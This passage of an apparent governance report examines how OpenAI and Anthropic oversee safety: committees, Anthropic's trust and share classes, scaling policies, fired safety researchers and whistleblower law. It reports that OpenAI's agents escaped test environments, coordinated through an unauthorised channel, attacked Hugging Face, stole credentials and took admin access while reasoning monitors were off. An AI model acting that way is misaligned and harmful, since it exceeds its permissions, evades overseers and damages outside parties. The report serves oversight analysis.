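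The lack of pushback may mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they could easily accept. Kolter is a director of the nonprofit and was testifying in a case against it, so he had some reason to present its oversight as effective. But he was under oath and claimed only two instances, so his testimony is good evidence that the committee has slowed some releases. He spoke of requests, however, and nobody has reported what happens when the committee demands a delay and management refuses.

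### The Hugging Face incident

The committee's hardest test was the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which did not involve a release. The attack happened when OpenAI's agents broke out of isolated environments during internal cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal-only research model running with reduced safeguards.

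Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages through a channel that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, according to Not For Private Gain. They copied private code and stole credentials from Hugging Face. Agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. The coalition's account, which draws on OpenAI's reports and press coverage, shows that staff had several earlier chances to intervene:

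| Date in 2026 | Signs and responses |
|---|---|
| May | A team notices agents from separate test environments exchanging messages, but does not understand the significance |
| 27 June | Responders link suspicious activity to the evaluation, and advise that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI then repairs |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations |
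| Mid-July | Agents attack Hugging Face over a weekend |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models carried it out |

OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own models were responsible. It has monitors that scan a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but acknowledged that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

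The committee's publicly known involvement begins after the attack. OpenAI (2026) announced that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee", and a spokesperson repeated this to Fortune (2026). It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the messages in May, the advice of 27 June or the server crash, or whether the committee had a say in restarting the evaluations on 7 July.

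The review led to a technical report in August. Two outside research groups, Redwood Research and METR, published their own assessment, and METR has since agreed to carry out longer assessments inside the company, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He called it "reckless" that the company had not acted more drastically once researchers knew what the agents were doing.

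Not For Private Gain concludes that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. That is easier to see in hindsight, and the team that noticed the messages in May may have had little reason to expect an attack on another company. The advice of 27 June is harder to defend, because by then, two weeks before the attack, staff had connected the suspicious activity to a particular evaluation. Stopping the evaluation would have delayed some tests but no product, so even a false alarm would have done little harm.

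Either the committee knew about the June warning and its members made a serious mistake by letting the tests continue, or it did not know and could not have used its power to halt a release. The 2025 agreement entitles Kolter to attend the company's board meetings and receive the same safety and security information as its directors. But managers choose what to send the board, so Kolter may never hear of an incident they consider too minor for the directors.

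### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls, over the incident. Bonta alleges that they misled the public about the safety of their testing and created a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. His office argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

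The complaint goes beyond Hugging Face. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. The complaint describes the company's response to his subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

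CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state seemed to be picking on one company for a problem all the leading developers had found. He said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what went wrong. In Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he listed the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals.

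Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. But Not For Private Gain argues that those incidents came from test environments that an outside supplier had set up wrongly, and that OpenAI was the only developer whose staff discovered the problem early and then failed to fix it properly. Similar problems at other developers do not explain why OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July.

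No court has ruled on the allegations. Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI operates, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The claims reported in the press rest on consumer protection and nuisance law, not on a breach of the 2025 agreement, and do not involve the committee. But the nonprofit is a defendant, and its supervision of the company could become an issue. If the case proceeds, Bonta's lawyers could ask for the committee's minutes and find out what its members knew before the attack.

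### Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's management announced the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, and no public account credits the committee with it. The committee's members may have pressed for the delay in private, or managers may have expected them to object. It is equally possible that management would have delayed the model without a committee. The case shows that OpenAI's managers will sometimes hold back a model themselves, and it should not count as a third use of the committee's power.

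The claim that the committee cleared the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, also has no public confirmation. Under the 2024 arrangements, managers should have briefed the members on the model's safety tests. The release suggests that the committee did not order a halt, but the members could have approved the model, attached conditions or just not objected.

The decision deserved close attention because OpenAI had classified Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the higher of its two risk thresholds. OpenAI's 2025 framework said the company would update the document before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had classified Astra as Critical without first adding the safeguards such a model would need. OpenAI described protections for Astra, including isolated test environments and additional monitoring, but the coalition complained that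 the company was improvising them. The committee's members can stop a model that meets OpenAI's thresholds, but they would have had to judge Astra's protections without a settled standard, which would have made stopping it harder to justify.

### Part-time directors and overlapping boards

Critics doubt that a few part-time directors can supervise a company of OpenAI's size. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff to help the committee oversee the company. The nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly for grantmaking and general operations, and still had no chief executive in September. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who signed the report, had been "cautiously optimistic" about the committee in 2025, particularly if it could hire staff.

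The company can point to the regular briefings from management and the meetings with safety teams. At the trial Taylor, who chairs both boards, offered a different defence, describing the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That is a reasonable description of where the researchers work but a poor answer to the criticism, because the attorneys general left the committee with the nonprofit so that it could check the company's safety work.

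The committee seems to have a legal way to get more help. Under the California agreement, the company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The committee could therefore ask for a few engineers who work only for it. But engineers on loan from the company might hesitate to criticise managers who will later decide whether to promote them, so the nonprofit would do better to hire some of its own.

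The other main complaint is that the nonprofit's board and the company's board overlap. When OpenAI made its agreements, Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) quoted a commentator who expected a "pretty active role" for the committee but saw the likely overlap as a big open question. By early September 2026, all of the nonprofit's ten directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including D'Angelo, an original member of the committee, whose company Quora is a large customer.

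The rule that directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions answers part of this criticism. A person who sits on both boards owes the same duty on each when deciding whether a model is safe. Directors with both seats must also take annual training on their duties. But they will still know that a delay would hurt the company's plans, including the stock market listing it hopes to complete by 2027. The rule also applies only once somebody has recognised a decision as a matter of safety or security.

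On 9 September 2026 the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and US government adviser, to its board. This met a condition that OpenAI add, within a year, a second nonprofit director with no seat on the company's board. The appointment came about six weeks before the deadline, during an uproar over safety, and OpenAI Report Card, a website run by critics of the company, called it the "bare minimum". The timing gives some reason to suspect that OpenAI did only what was required, but it reveals little about how Christiano will act. He has technical knowledge and owes no duty to the company's investors. However, he and Kolter have only two of the 11 votes on the nonprofit's board, too few to protect the committee if the other directors want to weaken it.

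OpenAI could answer some of the criticism in its first annual report on progress toward its mission, which the agreement also requires. It had not published one by September 2026, and none seems to have appeared since. The agreement does not require the report to cover the committee's work. Not For Private Gain wants it to disclose when the committee delayed a model, how OpenAI told the committee about safety incidents, and what staff and money the committee has. A short account of the two formal requests would be a good start. OpenAI could publish the length and result of each delay without including technical details that might help an attacker.

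### An internal audit team

Publishing more would help outsiders, but the committee may also have lacked information. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Jonas Schuett proposed that AI developers employ internal auditors, as many large companies already do, to check whether their risk controls work. Internal auditors report to the board, usually through its audit committee, so the managers who run the controls do not decide what the directors hear.

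At OpenAI, auditors could check the logs to see whether the company was keeping a safety promise, such as monitoring AI agents during internal use. Before the Hugging Face incident, such a check could have revealed that the monitors were not running on the cybersecurity evaluations. The auditors would report the problem to Kolter's committee and check later whether OpenAI had fixed it. Schuett also suggests that auditors could be a contact point for whistleblowers. An engineer who disagreed with the advice of 27 June could then have reached the committee without going through the managers responsible for the tests.

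The 2025 agreement already requires the company's board to have an audit and risk committee of independent directors. Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that this committee exists. If an audit team reported only to the committee, Kolter would depend on the company's board for the team's findings, so he and his colleagues would need to receive the reports directly.

Schuett acknowledges that audits add friction, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on auditors being able to spot bad practice. The committee could reduce the risk of capture by controlling the chief auditor's appointment, pay and dismissal. Finding people with enough expertise may be harder, since the best candidates are often the engineers who built the systems. Auditors on a quarterly schedule could easily have missed the two weeks between the June warning and the attack,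 so staff would also need to report any escape from a test environment to the committee at once.

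## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and safety procedure

A committee at OpenAI can order the company to halt a release, but at Anthropic only the board is publicly known to have that power. The main outside check on the board is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees elect most of the directors but cannot stop a release themselves, so much depends on the directors they chose long before a dispute. The trust is not publicly known to have changed any decision at the company.

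### The trustees

Anthropic created the trust in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and an arrangement meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Management has some influence over who joins, because the trustees choose new members "in consultation with Anthropic", according to the company's announcement of the appointment of Richard Fontaine, a national security expert.

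The newest trustee is Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, who joined in July 2026. Anthropic listed the other trustees as Fontaine, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and the trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health. Four of the trust's five places were then filled.

None of the four trustees is a technical AI safety researcher. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts two of the original trustees, Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, as AI safety experts. Both had left by May 2024, Christiano for a US government post and Matheny because of a possible conflict of interest. Christiano now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share-offering document, says the trust "continues to look like a good governance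 body, not an AI safety body". Trustees with these backgrounds can judge whether managers are being honest with them, but they would need help to tell whether a worrying test result indicates a real danger.

### The share that elects directors

The trust's power comes from a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove certain directors. In late 2023 the trust chose one of five directors, and Anthropic expected that to rise to three, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. When Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, the share let the trust elect four of seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

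The trust has not always filled its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), published by the blogger loops on 7 October, lists three directors elected by the trust: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps left the board in May. Stockholders had elected the other three directors: Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president; and Yasmin Razavi, who represented investors with preferred shares.

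The public offering added a second centre of control. Anthropic's seven co-founders now hold a Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share, together 49.9 percent on general matters |
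| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain special matters only |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1 percent on general matters |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors, and generally nothing else |

The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared seven versions of Anthropic's offering document and found that the first draft left control with the trust, while a later one added Class F, the founders' share. A majority of the founders decides how to vote the share. If they cannot agree, its votes are cast in the same proportions as everyone else's. Nobody has disclosed what the trustees thought of the change.

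The founders cannot use Class F to remove the trust's directors. The trust has no say over the other three seats. Its directors have a majority only when all four are in place and vote together.

### How others can change the trust

Anthropic's founders and lawyers called the trust an experiment and gave stockholders a way to override the trustees. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original rules for changing the trust. Most changes would need the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the stockholders, but a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees. The required supermajority would grow as the trust gained board seats.

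The exact figures are harder to establish. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026) says that before November 2025 one of two routes required 75 percent of the voting power, but that entry is a machine-made summary and only weak evidence. According to the earlier forum post, stockholders could apparently overrule the trust on terms that outsiders could not see, and Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Fortune (2026) later described a paper by Fried and Reiter, which also found that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. They still judged Anthropic's arrangement better than OpenAI's, but did not think it removed the conflict between mission and profit.

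Amazon and Google, Anthropic's largest backers, may have less influence here than the size of their stakes suggests. Each stake is worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, but *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes a 2024 press report that neither company held voting shares, so their holdings would not count towards the supermajority.

Loops searched Anthropic's certificate of incorporation before the offering and found no clause that let other stockholders override the trust. Converting the trust's Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent. Loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

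Since the offering, company insiders seem best placed to overrule the trust. By thezvi's reading of the offering document, the founders and employees can do it together. Employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, which gives more weight to staff who have given up some of their financial interest. Even so, executives whose decision the trustees had challenged could override them with help from the staff who built the model.

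The founders' and the employees' special shares both expire once enough founders have left, which would make the trust much harder to overrule. By thezvi's estimate, this will happen well after the date by which Anthropic expects AI to have transformed the world. If so, the trust will be easiest to overrule during the years its designers worried about most.

### The week before a disputed launch

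The Class T share entitles Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. That would cover a merger, but not obviously the release of a new model. If several engineers thought a model's safeguards were too weak a few days before its planned release, the trustees might not hear about it.

If the trustees do hear, they can ask questions. Managers would probably answer, because Anthropic describes the trustees as advisers to the board and management on critical decisions, particularly about the risks of AI. The outside evaluators whom Amodei has promised to embed in the company might give the trustees a second opinion. But managers are free to reject the trustees' advice.

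The trustees would then turn to the directors they elected. On a full board, those four could vote to hold the release or even dismiss Amodei. But the trustees cannot instruct them, because directors must use their own judgment about what is best for the company and its public purpose. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, so they would be the natural people to call. They could ask for the test results before Friday, but their committee has no publicly documented power to hold a release on its own.

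With the board as it stood in early October, the trust's three directors could not have won a vote on their own. If the other three had opposed them, the vote would have tied, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties. The trust's directors could have stayed away and left the board one short of the four it needed for a valid meeting, but that would not have delayed the model, because management does not need a board meeting to release one.

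The trustees' best option would have been to fill the empty seat with someone who shared their concern, turning the tie into a majority of four to three. They would have had to agree on a candidate by, say, Tuesday, and that person would have had to accept, read the evidence and vote by Friday. That would have been very fast for a seat that had been vacant for more than four months. The trustees could also have replaced one of their own directors who refused to support a delay, but that would have put them in open conflict with management and might have provoked the founders and employees to overrule the trust.

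A delay right therefore works better in a dispute over one release, because the members of OpenAI's committee need only agree among themselves, while Anthropic's trustees must work through directors who may disagree with them. But the trust can influence a wider range of decisions. A board majority can stop a training run or the internal use of a model, whereas OpenAI's agreement with California explicitly lets the committee stop only releases. If the trustees fill all four seats with people who understand the technology and will vote against Amodei when necessary, they may never need to act in the last week before a release.

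### Who decides under the Responsible Scaling Policy

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, managers make the decision that the trustees would dispute. Like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy links the dangers of a model to the safeguards it needs. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023, a second in October 2024 and version 3.0 in February 2026.

Version 2 left the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of making the policy work. Before deploying a model, they had to send their decision to the board and the trust, along with the evidence and any feedback from staff and outside experts. This gave the trustees a right to information about releases, which the Class T share does not clearly do. But neither the trust nor the board had to approve the release, and they could have received the decision only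 a few hours beforehand.

The Responsible Scaling Officer had more power than anyone else below the chief executive. The officer approved training and deployment decisions, interpreted unclear parts of the policy and checked that the safety work had enough resources. Staff could report suspected breaches to the officer anonymously, and Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation. Complaints about the officer went to one or more directors instead. If a breach posed a material risk of catastrophe, the officer had to tell the board promptly.

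An officer who refused to approve a model could delay it, at least on paper. In October 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, one of its co-founders, this officer. As a founder he is difficult for Amodei to intimidate, and he has one of the seven votes that control the Class F share. But he is hardly independent of the company's commercial success. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the offering document lists about 242 million shares for him, including certain stock options. At the offer price of $83, they would be worth around $20 billion. The founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which weakens his personal financial motive but doesn't remove it.

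Version 3.0 is built around Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of Anthropic's models and give the company's case that its safeguards are adequate, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which describe planned safety work. Internal and external reviewers examine the Risk Reports. A reviewer who disagrees can record the objection and may embarrass the company, but has no known power to hold back a model. In the terms used for OpenAI, this is a right to scrutiny, and its value depends on how much of the criticism reaches the directors and the public.

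### The end of the pause pledge

Under the original policy, Anthropic would pause development if its models became too dangerous for the safeguards it had ready, and resume when the safeguards caught up. itbb's *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical newsletter, points out that the policy only implied this pause and had, from the start, a clause that let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers did not match them.

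Version 3.0 removed the pledge, so Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and that Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Amodei has since called for the whole industry to slow down, but thezvi concludes from the offering document that Anthropic will not slow down alone.

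This argument has some merit, because a pause by one company may reduce the total danger very little if a rival releases an equally capable model a month later. But it applies to almost any precaution that puts a company at a disadvantage. It is also strongest when competition is fierce, so a promise that lapses whenever a rival is close offers little protection when managers are most tempted to neglect safety.

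Critics see the loss of the pledge as part of a longer retreat. Itbb describes a series of weaker versions of the policy, each adopted at a higher valuation. When version 2 replaced some numerical limits with more general descriptions in October 2024, SaferAI, a group that rates developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. By October 2025 the score had fallen to 1.7. Both cuts came before the pledge was dropped. The timing of the policy changes is what one would expect if money caused them, but it cannot prove that, because valuations rose across the industry in those years.

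The change is also the best available test of the trust. Under the rules of version 2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed amendments, and the board approved them after consulting the trust. The trustees therefore had a right to be consulted about removing Anthropic's best-known safety promise, but not to block its removal. Nobody has published their advice, the directors' votes or any objections from staff. The trustees may have opposed the change and lost, or they may have agreed that a pause by one company was pointless.

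Requiring the trust's consent for changes to the policy would have made the outcome easier to judge, because the public would have known whether the trustees approved the weaker version or blocked it. But it would also give a veto over a long, technical document to trustees who currently include no technical AI safety researchers. A narrower rule, requiring consent only for changes that remove or weaken a commitment, might work better.

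Managers can still delay a model without a pledge. In October 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed its Mythos model for four months for safety reasons (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*), a substantial delay in such a competitive market. He presented it as the company's own choice, and there is no public sign that the trust or the board forced it. An engineer who wants a similar delay for the next model can cite Mythos as a precedent but can no longer hold management to a promise.

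### Can the design withstand the pressure for profit?

Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, doubts that structures of this kind can withstand financial pressure. In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), written after OpenAI's directors failed to remove Sam Altman, he argued that even inventive governance struggles to restrain the profit motive. Investors, executives and employees with large sums at stake will look for ways around a body that could limit their gains. At OpenAI, a threat to leave was enough to overcome the board without changing any rule.

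Anthropic's lawyers designed the trust partly to avoid a crisis of that kind. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Brian Israel, then the company's general counsel, spent the weekend after Altman's dismissal telling investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. The directors answer to stockholders as well as to the mission, and the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive or any other employee. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that stability was a central aim. She still thought a similar crisis was possible, and a board with a trust-elected majority does have the legal power to dismiss Amodei.

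The company's case is stronger on outside investors. Public stockholders cannot elect a majority of the board or outvote the founders on anything else. Michael Hiltzik complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) that they will have "zero voice" in how the company is run. That is an advantage for safety, because a fund that wants a model released sooner can do little except sell its shares. Anthropic has also warned investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, so they will find it harder to claim that a delay surprised them. However, directors who are hard to remove may also use their power badly.

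But much of the pressure that worried Tallarita comes from inside the company, and any director would feel it, even one with no shares. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within 12 months. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion. The company had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and could survive a delay of a few months. A long pause would be harder to survive, because Anthropic would still have to pay many of its bills without revenue from new models.

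Outside experts also said in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that Anthropic's structure leaves managers wide leeway to decide how to measure that benefit. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, expects the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly". A trustee who objects to a release must explain why it harms humanity in the long run, which is harder than citing next quarter's revenue to support it, as a manager can.

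The trustees could make their record easier to judge. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first in a planned annual series, ends with a commentary from the trust. Future editions could state, without naming models or revealing security flaws, how often the trustees received notice of a major decision, how often they advised against it and what management did next. Publishing the trust agreement would be even more useful, because it would show outsiders what it would take to overrule the trustees.

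Tallarita's argument fits the evidence so far better than Israel's assurance. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, and the founders gained a new controlling share shortly before the public offering. Neither change proves that profit was the motive, and the founders' share may well protect the mission from outside investors. But it could also let a future dispute end more quietly than OpenAI's did. If thezvi has read the offering document correctly, Anthropic's employees could join the founders and outvote the trustees.

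## Employees who object

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information, but the researchers believe it punished them for their safety work. The laws that protect employees who speak up are new and narrow, and none lets an employee hold back a release.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

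On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Safety staff monitor a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper arguing that companies should keep this monitoring possible.

OpenAI investigated the leak. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, the company suspected the three researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. In September, security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of the researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete automatically. A week later, OpenAI called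 the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

OpenAI has described its reasons only in general terms. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations of its information policies (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). On 9 October its research leaders wrote of "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had discussed publicly. They denied that OpenAI had ever fired anyone for raising concerns, and said it generally keeps employment matters private (The Indian Express, 2026). A spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

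The researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons and never explained in writing what information they had mishandled. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, the outside group that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He was OpenAI's main technical contact for that investigation and wrote that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). He had sent Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning visible, but says that he removed company secrets first and that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it.

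Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had received access for recruiting, later asked IT to remove it, and then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company thinks Wang did wrong. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt specifically denies leaking any to The Information.

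On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the Safety and Security Committee and two other OpenAI safety bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor models, and set clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups. They had heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

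OpenAI's research leaders replied that they agreed with the recommendations. The researchers had feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, but thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these fall short of the access Altman had promised.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI may have strong evidence but be unable to publish it without revealing the secrets it wants to protect, or it may have treated minor or tolerated behaviour as misconduct. The deleted messages make the dispute harder to resolve because they cannot be used to clear the researchers or confirm the company's suspicions.

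Some of the distrust stems from April 2024, when OpenAI fired two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner says he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He also says the company had formally warned him for sending the board a memo about the risk of espionage, as thezvi recounts in *OpenAI #8*. But that dispute is not evidence of what Korbak, Balesni or Wang did.

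On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three fired employees had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to fire them. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*), and requested answers by 13 November. No reply appears to be public, and no court or regulator is known to have made a finding on the dismissals.

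Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders. Nobody has measured how widespread this fear is, and he is not a neutral witness. But even if OpenAI had good grounds, employees who do not know them will struggle to judge which conversations are safe.

### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

OpenAI once used contracts to restrict what people could say after they left. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said he gave up his equity to stay free to criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

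Altman said he had not known about the threat to employees' shares and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned equity. It dropped the threat and released former employees from their promise not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual. Anthropic later promised, in version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, not to use such terms to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

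In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (reprinted in full in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*). The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law mainly protects people who report illegal conduct, while many of the dangers of AI involve nothing illegal. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reasonably complained that they gave few details of the recklessness they alleged, but the signatories' point was that confidentiality agreements prevented them from saying more.

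They made four demands, and companies and lawmakers have since met some of them in part:

| Demand | Progress by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no loss of earned pay for making it | Partly met: OpenAI dropped its terms, and California bans contracts that block certain safety reports |
| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Partly met: California requires an anonymous internal channel, but no independent body |
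| A culture of open criticism that still protects trade secrets | Disputed: OpenAI says it has one, while the researchers it dismissed say people are afraid to speak |
| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes fail | Mostly unmet: EU law gives some protection, but California's AI law does not |

### What California's SB 53 protects

California enacted the most specific American law on these disclosures, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, Anthropic supported the bill and two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

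The special protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluator qualifies, but a product designer who sees the same test result probably does not. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the designer if they reported a suspected breach of the law.

California's *SB 53* protects covered employees who report developer activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose "a specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk. They may also report breaches of the act's transparency rules. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a model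 evading its developer's control.

The employee can report the problem to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix it. The developer may not retaliate for such a report or enforce a contract that prevents it. These protections do not cover reports to journalists or outside safety groups.

Larger developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. Vensure's *California enacts new safety and disclose requirements for AI systems* puts the threshold at more than $500 million in revenue. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, a lower standard than reasonable cause. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and response. It must also share summaries with officers and directors quarterly, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections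 for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

The quarterly summaries give directors regular news of employees' concerns, even if the chief executive would rather not raise them. This could help with the problem OpenAI's directors had in 2023, when they relied on screenshots from one executive. But the company runs the channel and prepares the summaries, so a manager could still make a serious report look routine.

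Employees can sue if the developer retaliates. Once they show that their disclosure contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised information about employees' disclosures. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the report to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or an employee's confidentiality, so it may reveal little about individual cases.

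### An evaluator with four days

Suppose Ruth tests models for biological risks at a large developer in San Francisco. On Monday she finds that, even with its safeguards on, a model due for release on Friday will help a user through a difficult step in making a dangerous virus. Her manager thinks the test exaggerates the danger and wants to go ahead with the release.

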